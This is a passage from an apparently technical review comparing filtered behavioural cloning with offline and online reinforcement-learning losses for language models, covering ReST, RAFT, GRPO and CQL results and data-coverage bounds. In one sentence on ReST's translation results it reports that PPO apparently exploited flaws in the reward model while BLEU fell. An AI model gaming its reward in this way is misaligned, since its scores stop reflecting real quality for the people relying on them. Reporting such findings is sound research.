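The main comparison used WMT 2020. Each loss got one Grow step and one Improve step with the filter at 0.8, and a control run cloned all the samples from the Grow step without a filter. Cloning earned the highest average reward on the test set. GOLD, BVMPO and offline actor-critic all improved on the supervised model but finished behind cloning. On the same dataset, cloning also stayed ahead of GOLD at every number of Improve steps. On IWSLT, cloning with three Improve steps beat every GOLD and BVMPO run. Gulcehre and colleagues plot these results without printing the scores, so the order of the losses is clearer than the size of the gaps. (Human raters ordered the variants differently.)

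Two other approaches did so badly that they appear only in an appendix on negative results. Policies that chose tokens with a learned Q-function did worse than the supervised model, even when training started from the supervised checkpoint. Gulcehre and colleagues point to the 32,000-token vocabulary as an explanation, since the StarCraft researchers had also found that offline Q-learning performs poorly with large action spaces. The Decision Transformer brought no notable gain.

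For IWSLT they do give exact scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the ReST rows use the cloning loss.

| Method | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 million |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |

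Imitating the model's own samples without a filter added only 1.0 point. Filtering added 5.9 more, and a second Grow step with its own filtering added another 5.3. The loss was the same throughout, so the whole gain came from selecting and renewing the data.

PPO's score is weak evidence about online reinforcement learning in general. Gulcehre and colleagues used the PPO set-up from an earlier translation study, and PPO's BLEU score fell by nearly 8 points during training, while ReST's did not change. They took the drop as a sign that PPO was exploiting flaws in the reward model.

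### Do the stated explanations fit?

Gulcehre and colleagues attribute cloning's better results to the difficulty of learning value functions, citing sparse rewards, credit assignment, sensitivity to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and limited exploration in the Grow step. They add that offline reinforcement learning has little opportunity to outperform cloning in a deterministic environment.

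This can't explain why GOLD lost, because GOLD doesn't learn a value function.

For BVMPO and offline actor-critic, the value diagnostics show that sparse rewards did not stop the value network from fitting its training data, which rules out the simplest version of the explanation. Besides the Spearman rank correlation above 99% mentioned earlier, the network's predictions had a Kendall correlation of 92.4% with the reward model's scores on that data. This means the network put two randomly chosen training samples in the right order about 96% of the time.

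The same figures don't show that the values were useful. Gulcehre and colleagues report no accuracy on held-out translations, and their correlations seem to pool samples from all source sentences. IWSLT has about 160,000 source sentences, so only about one random pair of samples in 160,000 compares two translations of the same sentence. Like the value network that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested, this one could score well just by predicting which sentences are easy, even if it couldn't distinguish good translations of a sentence from bad ones.

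All the losses trained on the same samples, so limited exploration should have hurt every one of them. It could explain why the more elaborate losses would have little advantage over cloning, but not why they did worse. Determinism could also explain only the lack of an advantage, because on a tree of stored responses with a fixed scorer, value learning and a strict filter prefer the same response and should perform equally well.

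Hyperparameter sensitivity is more plausible. BVMPO has several settings that cloning lacks, and a poor choice of any of them could outweigh the method's gains. Gulcehre and colleagues mention trying longer look-aheads for GOLD and a declining penalty for BVMPO, but they do not say how much tuning each loss received.

The experiment's design suggests another explanation, which they don't discuss. The filter had already removed every translation that scored 0.8 or less, so the rival losses could only redistribute weight among good translations. If a sentence's average score was 0.7, the surviving translations had advantages between 0.1 and 0.3, and an error of 0.1 in the value estimate is large on that scale. The filter also removed the low-scoring translations, which could have helped an actor-critic learn what to avoid. The experiment therefore shows that reweighting filtered samples didn't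 help, but not how these losses would have done on the unfiltered data.

### Offline losses for dialogue

*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared filtered cloning with a Decision Transformer on customer-service and booking conversations. A small language model first learned to imitate human agents and then generated several replies to each conversation. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to the human agent's reply, as measured automatically by BERTScore, and 0 otherwise.

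As in ReST's comparison, one control run cloned all the generated data, good and bad. The figures below show the percentage of an 82-million-parameter model's replies that earned the reward after training on 20% or 80% of the data.

| Method | ABCD, 20% / 80% | MultiWoz, 20% / 80% | TaskMaster-3, 20% / 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.6 | 13.0 | 44.6 |
| Cloning everything | 26.9 / 28.5 | 14.8 / 16.3 | 43.8 / 45.0 |
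| Cloning the top replies | 28.1 / 30.7 | 15.0 / 17.9 | 43.1 / 45.3 |
| Decision Transformer | 29.9 / 32.1 | 17.0 / 17.1 | 43.6 / 46.0 |

With 20% of the data, the Decision Transformer beat filtered cloning on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. With 80%, it scored higher on two and lower on the third. Sodhi and colleagues explain that the filter discards information that the Decision Transformer keeps, and that this matters less when data are plentiful. The gap was also smaller with a larger model. On ABCD, a 355-million-parameter model scored 33.1% with filtered cloning and 33.4% with the Decision Transformer.

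This result looks like the opposite of ReST's, but the two experiments used different rewards. ReST's Decision Transformer handled continuous scores. With a binary reward, the network only has to learn the difference between two labels, and the user can always request the better one.

Sodhi and colleagues also expected the Decision Transformer to match ILQL, because they suspected that dialogue forms a tree in which a value-based method has nothing to stitch together. They did not test this directly. They found ILQL more effective at ranking replies than at writing them, so they used it only to choose among replies from the starting model. On ABCD, the replies it picked earned the reward 28.5% of the time, compared with 26.6% for replies ranked by the filtered clone and 25.7% for the Decision Transformer. On TaskMaster-3, the Decision Transformer did slightly better than ILQL, at 44.2% to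 43.9%. At least on ABCD, then, the value function had learned something about which replies were good, but these results don't show whether it could produce a better policy.

PPO again did poorly, scoring 27.4% on ABCD, no better than the starting model. Its reward fluctuated during training, and each pass through the data took about four times as long as it did with filtered cloning. In a separate test on ABCD, Sodhi and colleagues kept the Decision Transformer's training method but collected new replies from the current policy at every pass. This version did about as well as the offline one at first and was ahead by the fifth pass.

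### Expert iteration on grade-school maths

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared expert iteration with return conditioning and PPO on maths problems with checkable answers, using Llama-2 models. Its version of expert iteration sampled 96 solutions to each training question and cloned the distinct correct ones, restarting from the base model each round. The figures are GSM8K accuracies in per cent, with one answer per question.

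| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 41 | 48 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 |
| Return conditioning | 45 | 51 |
| PPO, reward for the final answer | 44 | 51 |
| PPO, rewards for intermediate steps | 43 | 50 |
| PPO, learned reward model | 46 | 51 |

Expert iteration, a form of filtered cloning, again did better than PPO, but the two methods trained on different data. PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 samples, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day, because PPO's memory needs slowed its sampling. In runs without prior supervised training, Havrilla and colleagues also tried expert iteration with only four samples per question in each round. It then used about as many samples as PPO, and its final accuracy was only a few points lower than with 96 samples per question.

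The result also depended on the starting point. Without supervised training, the 7B model reached 32% on GSM8K with PPO and 31% with expert iteration. On SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, expert iteration reached 58% and PPO 44%.

Havrilla and colleagues trained the return-conditioned model on solutions written by the best model that expert iteration had produced, which should have given it an advantage. They sampled many completions from each step and labelled the step good if at least half of them reached the right answer, and bad otherwise. But the trained model often wrote valid steps after a "bad" label, so it had not learned what the labels meant. Training on an equal mix of good and bad steps gave the worst results, and adding more good steps helped.

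Havrilla and colleagues give two reasons why the simple methods kept up with PPO. One is that reasoning tasks are deterministic, whereas PPO has its advantage in tasks where chance plays a large part. The other is weak exploration, which they support by measuring how often at least one of 96 attempts was correct. This figure stopped rising early in training. With half the usual supervised training, the 7B model already solved 76% of questions within 96 attempts, compared with 80% after expert iteration. Training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

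Their experiments also partly test ReST's sparse-reward explanation. If the lack of intermediate rewards had been holding PPO back, rewards for individual steps should have raised accuracy, but it fell by a point. The test is only partial because those rewards depended on how well a step matched a reference solution, and so penalised correct alternatives.

### RAFT against GRPO

These three comparisons are dated, because they used small translation models, GPT-2, and Llama-2, and the responses were short. By 2025, researchers were training models to write long chains of reasoning that end in a checkable answer, and the main alternative to filtered cloning was GRPO, an online method.

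*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared behavioural cloning with reinforcement learning, using fresh samples for both. In each iteration, the current model answered 1,024 maths problems four times each. RAFT cloned the correct answers, while GRPO trained on both correct and incorrect ones. The table gives average percentage accuracy over three maths benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per question.

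| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not tested |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ still trains only on correct answers, but it multiplies each token's term by an importance ratio and clips it. Once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction since the batch was sampled, that token stops contributing to the update. RAFT with the ratio alone did worse than ordinary RAFT, so the clipping is needed. With both changes, cloning came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the Llama model, which are gaps too small to establish a ranking.

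There is a mathematical reason to expect a close result. If the samples come from the current policy and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average update from cloning the correct answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla J(\pi)$$

This is exactly the policy gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Gulcehre and colleagues noticed a similar connection at the start of an Improve step, when the policy being trained is still close to the one that produced the samples. With a stored dataset, the equality stops holding as training continues, but RAFT restores it in every iteration.

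GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. For a prompt that the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, the average update becomes approximately $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Compared with RAFT, this gives a prompt with a 10% success rate about 1.7 times as much weight relative to one with a 50% success rate. Xiong and colleagues found that this normalisation made very little difference.

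RAFT improved faster than GRPO in the first 100 to 200 iterations, but the variety of its answers then shrank quickly and GRPO overtook it. Noise in RAFT's updates may contribute to this. If all four sampled answers to a problem are correct, GRPO makes no update, while RAFT still makes those four answers more likely at the expense of correct answers it happened not to sample.

Reinforce, a basic policy-gradient method, gives correct answers a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of −1. It scored lower than RAFT on the Llama model despite also training on incorrect answers. Xiong and colleagues attribute much of GRPO's lead over Reinforce to the prompts on which every answer is wrong. GRPO ignores these prompts, while Reinforce makes every answer to them less likely.

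### A wider gap with stored samples

The results differ when cloning doesn't get fresh samples. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with one round of filtered cloning on a synthetic task. In each problem, the model must filter and transform a range of integers, then report a count, sum or similar result, which a program checks.

The design favoured cloning, because Chaudhry ran 27 trials to find good learning rates and training lengths for it but gave GRPO a single untuned recipe from an earlier paper. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and each main result averages three training runs. On the easy and mixed problems, both methods used 19,200 samples. Cloning's samples all came from the base model at the start, while GRPO's came from the current policy over 300 steps. The curated set contains the mixed problems that the base model solved in some but not all of eight attempts.

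| Training problems | Filtered cloning | GRPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

These are accuracies on 300 test problems, where the base model scored 67.3%, so filtered cloning left accuracy roughly unchanged. Answer length does not explain GRPO's lead over filtered cloning. GRPO's models wrote longer solutions and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a wrong answer. GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every cut-off answer from a cloned model counted as correct and every one from a GRPO model as wrong. On problems larger than any in the training set, so many of GRPO's answers were cut off that Chaudhry draws no conclusion.

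In theory, one round of filtering could have done much better. Its target, as *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) also derives, is the base model restricted to correct answers. A model that reached that target on every problem would never be wrong. A real model learns something narrower from the kept samples, most of which come from problems it can already solve. Hard problems made up 34% of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples, or 7%.

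The test results follow the same pattern. On the easiest third of the test problems, both methods scored between 92% and 97%. On the hardest third, the base model scored 29.0%, the cloned models 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO models 40.7% to 58.0%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 98% of a 100-problem sample, slightly more than the GRPO models did. As in Havrilla and colleagues' experiments, training made the model more reliable without extending the range of problems it could solve.

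Training on the curated problems did not help cloning. Chaudhry had expected it to recover most of GRPO's advantage, because GRPO gets no signal from problems on which all its answers are right or all are wrong. Two single-run controls show that GRPO's gain depended on the reward. The same recipe scored 47.7% with a random reward and 63.7% with a reward for answer format alone.

A less controlled comparison from February 2026 points the same way. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to solve olympiad problems with hints from a teacher model that had access to the answer. One version was trained by cloning the successful dialogues from a single round of sampling, and the other with online GRPO. On maths problems revealed piece by piece, the starting model scored 62.7%, the cloned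 version 67.1% and the GRPO version 69.9%. The 95% intervals of the two trained versions just overlap. GRPO also discounted reward across turns, which the filter did not, so the two versions differed in the loss, the freshness of the data and the treatment of the reward.

### Separating the loss from fresh data

Chaudhry tried to separate the two effects by running cloning in three rounds on the curated problems. The total number of samples stayed the same, but the second and third rounds used samples from the latest policy. Accuracy rose from 66.9% with one round to 70.1% with three, which closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO.

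The table lists this experiment alongside the others that changed only one thing at a time. All figures are percentage-point gains in accuracy on maths or the counting task.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Stored samples | Filtered cloning to OREO (Wang and colleagues) | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| Loss | Fresh samples each iteration | RAFT to GRPO (Xiong and colleagues) | 2.5 and 4.0 |
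| Loss | Fresh samples each iteration | RAFT++ to GRPO (Xiong and colleagues) | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Freshness | DPO loss | Initial samples only to new samples every 100 steps (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 5.2 |
| Freshness | Cloning loss | One round to three rounds (Chaudhry) | 3.2 |
| Both | Problems and checker | One-round cloning to GRPO (Chaudhry) | 8.4 to 10.9 |

The models and tests differ, so the gains can't simply be added up. Still, renewing the samples improved results at least as much as most changes of loss did. With fresh samples and a clipped update, cloning performed almost identically to GRPO.

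This helps to explain why filtered cloning remains in use. *WHALE* (2026), which improves a model together with the software around it, trains the model by cloning its own accepted attempts. A frozen copy of the model generates new attempts at each sampling step. Later methods based on ReST have also moved towards fresh data. Zhoubian and colleagues keep the reward filter but replace the cloning loss with GRPO. They take the best stored solution to each problem, cut it off partway, usually near the beginning, and have the current policy write new endings. They never train the model to imitate the stored text. They report better results on coding benchmarks than ordinary GRPO. Since both methods use essentially the same loss, the gain seems to come from the choice of problems and starting points.

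About 7.7 points of Chaudhry's gap remain after three rounds of cloning. Part of that may come from fresher data, since GRPO renewed its samples 300 times. The rest would come from the loss, including what GRPO learns from wrong answers. Training with GRPO's loss on the stored samples would help separate these two effects, but Chaudhry did not run that experiment.

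## How data coverage limits every offline method

Every loss compared so far uses reward information only from stored responses. Suppose two scorers give the same score to every response in the dataset, but one gives 0 and the other gives 1 to a response that the sampler never produced. An offline loss trains the same model with either scorer because the stored scores are identical, so it cannot both favour the missing response when it is good and avoid it when it is bad.

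The targets derived earlier give zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the behaviour policy, because filtering and exponential weighting both multiply that probability by a weight. Pushing down bad responses frees some probability for others, but the loss does not direct it to good responses missing from the data rather than to nonsense. A neural network may still make an unseen response more likely because it resembles responses in the data, but developers can only find out whether this generalisation helped by sampling again.

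### The chance of missing a good response

Let $p$ be the probability that one sample passes the filter. If the samples are independent, the chance that none of $n$ samples passes is

$$P(\text{no passing sample}) = (1 - p)^n$$

The columns below use the numbers of candidates per source sentence in ReST's three translation datasets.

| Chance that one sample passes | None in 25 | None in 100 | None in 1,000 |
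|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 78% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

If the pass rate is $p$, a 95% chance of at least one passing sample takes about $3/p$ samples, or about 300 when $p$ is 1%.

With a continuous reward, extra samples also bring diminishing gains. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 25 samples is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000. Sampling 40 times as much therefore adds about 1.3 standard deviations.

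### Hard prompts and lost variety

Hard prompts drop out of the training set by the same arithmetic. An example is a set with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard prompts, with pass rates of 50%, 5% and 0.5%, and 25 samples drawn for each prompt.

| Pass rate | Prompts with at least one pass | Share of training set, keeping every pass | Share of training set, keeping one pass per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
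| 50% | 100% | 90% | 54% |
| 5% | 72% | 9% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 1% | 6% |

Chaudhry's filtered data contains few hard problems, a real example of limited coverage. If every problem in the mixed set was sampled equally often, the pass rates were about 9% on the hard problems and 58% on the rest. At a 9% pass rate, eight samples contain no correct answer almost half the time.

Repeated sampling rounds also reduce variety, even among responses that all pass. Suppose each round keeps $k$ passing responses to a prompt, and the model learns to reproduce only those responses, in exactly those proportions. The chance that two passing responses differ then shrinks on average by a factor of $1 - 1/k$ per round. With four kept responses, it falls to 42% of its original value after three rounds and to 6% after ten. With 100, it is still at 90% after ten rounds. Population geneticists call the equivalent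 process drift. It happens even when no response is preferred over another, because a response left out of one batch by chance cannot reappear in later ones.

A real network loses variety more slowly than this because it shares what it learns across prompts and keeps some probability on responses outside the batch. Still, RAFT drew only four samples per problem in each iteration, which may help explain why its answers lost variety so quickly.

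New rounds of sampling and training help when the model generalises. If it only memorised its training set, the second batch would repeat the first. Suppose a good response has a probability of 0.1%. A single batch of 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of containing it. A developer could instead draw 32 samples, train on the best of them, and draw 32 more. If that training makes the unseen response 32 times more likely, the second batch has a 65% chance of containing it, for a total of 64 samples. Gains stall when training on the kept responses no longer makes the missing ones more likely.

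On standard tests, good responses are more often rare than absent. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, drew 50 responses per prompt from several models, including Phi-3.5-Mini and Mistral-7B. For most pairs of model and test, most prompts had at least one correct answer among the 50. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses, because the tests included true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options would almost always be right at least once in 50 tries. The base model's 98% success within 64 attempts on Chaudhry's counting task is stronger evidence, and it fits Havrilla and colleagues' finding that training barely widened the range of solvable problems.

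### Widening the sampler's range

A quota limits how many responses each prompt contributes. In the example above, keeping one passing response per prompt raises the hard prompts' share of the training set from 1% to 6%. The quota adds no training examples for the 88% of hard prompts that have no passing sample. ReST's percentile filter would give those prompts training examples, but only poor ones.

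Adaptive sampling draws more responses for the prompts that need them. Suppose the developer keeps sampling each prompt until one response passes. This takes an average of 2 samples for an easy prompt, 20 for a medium one and 200 for a hard one, or 222 for one of each. If every prompt got the same number of samples, it would take about 780 per prompt, or 2,340 for the three, to get a passing response for 98% of hard prompts. The developer also needs a cap, since the model may be unable to produce a passing response to some prompts. The stopping rule is simple with a pass/fail checker, but with a continuous score it is less clear when a response is good enough to stop.

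Sampling at a higher temperature makes rare tokens more likely. Suppose a good response depends on a token with a probability of 1%, and the model gives the other 99% to a single alternative. ReST's temperature of 0.8 lowers the rare token's probability to 0.3%, so there is a 92% chance that none of 25 samples contains it. At a temperature of 1.2, its probability is 2.1% and that chance falls to 58%. But a higher temperature also raises the chance of a mistake at every other token, which matters more as responses get longer.

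Yang and colleagues list further exploration methods in their 2026 survey, including bonuses for varied output, extra rewards for novelty, tree search over partial responses, and curricula that order the prompts. These methods change which responses are available to score. An offline loss can benefit from the wider data, but it can't generate that data.

### A theory in which reinforcement learning wins

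Coverage has a precise definition in the theory of offline reinforcement learning, and the best-known comparison there comes out the opposite way from ReST's. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) ask in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* whether value-based learning can beat cloning even if cloning gets expert data. (Kumar had introduced conservative Q-learning two years earlier with other co-authors.)

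Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its steps that the best policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d^\mu(s,a)$ be the same share in the stored data. The coverage coefficient $C^*$ is the smallest number for which

$$d^*(s,a) \le C^*\, d^\mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

$C^*$ is 1 when the data come from the best policy, and it has no finite value when the best policy takes a step that the data never contain. In the running example, the best policy always gives D, which the behaviour policy gives 5% of the time, so $C^*$ is 20. Filtering at 0.7 raises D's share to 25% and lowers $C^*$ to 4.

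The analysis assumes that the total reward of an attempt never exceeds 1, as in a task that ends in success or failure. It also treats each state as a separate entry in a table. $H$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and $N$ is the number of stored steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best policy's reward is at most

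$$\text{cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{offline RL:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}$$

The first term for cloning contains no $N$, so more data will not remove it. It remains because cloning copies the behaviour policy's faults along with its strengths. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink to zero as the data grow. The algorithm in the proof backs up the highest value at each step, as Q-learning does, but subtracts a penalty that is larger for steps with few examples. Its estimates therefore stay below the true values, and it avoids steps that look good only because of a few lucky outcomes.

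These are worst-case bounds, and the cloning bound is often too loose to be informative. The shortfall can never exceed 1, but with 300 steps the first term of the cloning bound exceeds 1 once $C^*$ is above about 1.007. In the toy case, where $C^*$ is 20, the actual shortfall from cloning everything is 0.58.

When the data come from the best policy, reward-based learning has no advantage over cloning. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any offline learner there is a task with a deterministic expert on which the shortfall is at least of order $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$. Cloning matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. All the error comes from states missing from the dataset. A learner that can't generalise has to guess in those states, even if it has seen rewards elsewhere.

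Offline reinforcement learning can gain an advantage over cloning when $C^*$ is slightly above 1 and few states are critical. $C^*$ can be slightly above 1 even with a perfect expert, for instance if a robot starts from different positions after training. At a non-critical state, many actions are nearly as good as the best one. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways, but it must close its gripper correctly. Offline reinforcement learning can settle on any good action at non-critical states, while cloning tries to reproduce the expert's exact mixture of actions. Kumar and colleagues prove an advantage for one offline reinforcement learning algorithm when an attempt contains about one critical state on average. The proof also assumes that the data contain every action at every state a minimum number of times.

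### Why noisy data can help

According to the paper, offline reinforcement learning on noisy data can beat cloning on the same amount of expert data. If the expert never leaves the right path, the expert data contains no examples of returning to it. Noisy data also covers nearby states, so offline reinforcement learning can use the rewards to learn which actions lead back.

The result needs a stronger coverage condition. For some constant $b$, every step that takes up at least $b/H$ of the best policy's time must make up at least $b$ of the data. The bound becomes

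$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}} + \frac{H}{bN} + \sqrt{b} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|}{N}$$

The number of states no longer multiplies the horizon. Kumar and colleagues set $b$ to $\sqrt{H}/N$, which makes the second term $\sqrt{H}$, and contrast this with cloning's linear growth in $H$. Filtered cloning has the same linear growth. It can lower $C^*$ by dropping poor attempts, but if it keeps a tenth of the data, the $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$ term becomes ten times larger.

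This comparison makes reinforcement learning look better than it should. With that choice of $b$, the number of samples cancels out of the $\sqrt{H}$ term, so the bound does not tighten with more data, whereas cloning's does on expert data. A bound of $\sqrt{H}$ is also uninformative because the shortfall cannot exceed 1. The claim is more informative for a fixed $b$. Once $N$ is much larger than $H/b$, the part of the bound that depends on the horizon grows with $\sqrt{H}$ and shrinks with more data, but the whole bound never falls below about $\sqrt{b}$.

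### Robots, mazes and games

The experiments used CQL for offline reinforcement learning. Scripts generated the expert data for a simulated robot arm and for AntMaze, and people provided the door-opening data. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze. Scores are percentages, and those for expert data are averages over three runs.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
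|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close-open-grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Medium AntMaze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| Medium AntMaze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | – |
| Large AntMaze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Large AntMaze, varied starts | 1.3 | 0.0 | 5.1 | – |
| Door-opening | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |

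On the robot arm, switching to noisy data helped more than changing the loss. On open-grasp, switching from cloning to tuned CQL added 19 points with expert data, and training CQL on noisy data instead added another 40. The table has no result for cloning only the successful noisy attempts, so it is unclear whether the 40-point gain required a value function or only a wider range of successful attempts.

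On the medium maze, tuned CQL led by 2.7 points, well within the variation between runs. With varied starting positions, its lead grew to nearly 12 points, as the theory predicts. On the large maze, where both methods nearly always failed, varied starts turned a small lead for cloning into a small lead for tuned CQL. Cloning stayed ahead on door-opening.

Tuning determined the outcome of several of these comparisons. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without running it in the environment. If the Q-values became extremely negative, they treated this as overfitting and randomly switched off 40% of the Q-network's units during training. If the Q-values looked stable, they added a different regulariser to make better use of the network's capacity. For cloning, they reported the best checkpoint, which gave it an advantage.

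In seven Atari games, where an attempt can last 27,000 steps, CQL trained on noisy data again did much better than cloning the expert. It also beat a method that estimates the behaviour policy's values and then improves the policy once with advantage weights. Kumar and colleagues prove that several improvement steps can beat one by a margin that grows with the horizon, particularly when good actions are rare in the data and successful pieces of different attempts can be joined.

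### How much of this applies to text

Text with a fixed scorer has a sparse, bounded reward, but its states rarely repeat. Responses share only their beginnings, so the number of states $|\mathcal{S}|$ is about as large as the number of stored steps $N$. The term $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$ is then about $H$, and neither the cloning bound nor the reinforcement learning bound guarantees anything.

The noisy-data result fails for a related reason. An answer of $H$ tokens to a single prompt passes through $H$ different states, and their shares of the data cannot add up to more than one. The constant $b$ is therefore at most about $1/H$. Substituting this into the bound makes its first term $H/\sqrt{N}$, which is again linear in the horizon.

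Text also lacks most of the uncertainty that the penalty guards against, because with a fixed scorer a single sample reveals everything about that response's reward. A learner that simply chose the best of $n$ stored responses to a prompt would fall short by at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{C^*}\right)^n$$

on average, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a single best response. This is the missing-sample formula with $p = 1/C^*$. Training on only the best stored response achieves the same result without a value function, provided the model fits it exactly. The benefit of noisy data also survives in a different form. If a written solution contains a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, it passes an answer checker, and filtered cloning can learn the correction from it.

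The critical-state proof also needs examples of every action at every state, but Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues. They note that computing the KL-penalised optimum exactly requires listing every available action. With 25 samples in the toy case, response D is missing 28% of the time, and the weights then describe the best policy over the remaining responses.

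The analogy with critical states is more promising, because one wrong number can ruin a solution while many wordings of it are equally good. But cloning a mixture of equally good wordings doesn't lower the reward, so there is little benefit in training a language model to produce only one of them.

Tuning is easier for text because developers can sample from any checkpoint and score the output, though sampling still takes compute. Tuning changed CQL's score on the medium maze by 35 points, so a weak result for an offline method is hard to interpret when the amount of tuning is not reported, as in ReST.

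### Why cloning can handle long responses

The tabular bounds make cloning look bad on long tasks. In the standard analysis, one small mistake can take the model into unfamiliar text, where it makes more mistakes, so the loss of reward grows with the length of the task even when the total reward stays within a fixed range. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reaches a different conclusion by letting the policy generalise.

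Foster and colleagues analyse the ordinary next-token log-loss. Let $\pi_E$ be the policy that produced the training data, $n$ the number of complete responses, $R$ the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model could represent. If $\pi_E$ is deterministic and one of those policies, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the cloned policy $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies

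$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le 8R\, \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear in the bound because log-loss training estimates the distribution over complete responses, and the proof depends only on whether two policies differ anywhere in a response. If they agree throughout, they earn the same reward, and otherwise the lost reward is at most $R$, no matter how many more mistakes follow. The result also requires $|\Pi|$ to stay the same as responses get longer, which is plausible when one set of weights predicts every token, as in a transformer.

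The bound compares the cloned policy with its training data. It does not compare it with the best possible policy. For filtered cloning, the full shortfall has two parts:

$$J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \big[J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\pi^\tau)\big] + \big[J(\pi^\tau) - J(\hat{\pi})\big]$$

$\pi^\tau$ is the ideal filtered policy. The first bracket depends on the sampler's coverage and the filter, and equals 0.15 in the toy case with a threshold of 0.7. Foster and colleagues bound only the second bracket.

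A language model's samples are random, which normally slows learning. For a random expert, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and its size depends on how much the expert's reward varies. With a binary filter, every response from the ideal filtered policy earns exactly 1, so the variance is zero and the $1/n$ rate applies, even if the model can write a correct answer in thousands of ways.

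The weak assumption is that the model can represent the ideal filtered policy. The model can represent its own behaviour, but it may lack the knowledge to answer correctly every time, and one round of cloning on Chaudhry's task fell far short of that ideal. The filtered set also contains fewer hard prompts than the test set, so a guarantee for the first doesn't carry over to the second.

Foster and colleagues found that cloned policies lose more reward on longer tasks in some settings but not in others. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. The cloned policies lost no more reward at the longer horizons, and in the game they lost less. In a text task, where a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the correct order, the loss of reward rose with the number of symbols. The expert network's weights also grew with the length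 of the task, which Foster and colleagues take as a sign that longer sequences need a more complex policy. Weight size is only a rough proxy for complexity, but the result shows that a sparse reward and shared weights are not enough to stop the loss of reward from growing with length.

They also construct an artificial two-step example that separates better feedback from better coverage. At each state it visits, the learner sees the expert's advantage for every action. A learner that can choose which states to visit needs very few attempts to find a perfect policy, but attaching the same advantages to stored expert attempts does not reduce the amount of data needed. In this example, even perfect credit assignment cannot compensate for states missing from the data.

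### Best-of-N training and reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues compare cloning and reinforcement learning under the same coverage conditions. They study sharpening, in which a model learns to give the responses it already scores highest. The reward is the base model's own log-probability for the whole response, so there is no outside scorer.

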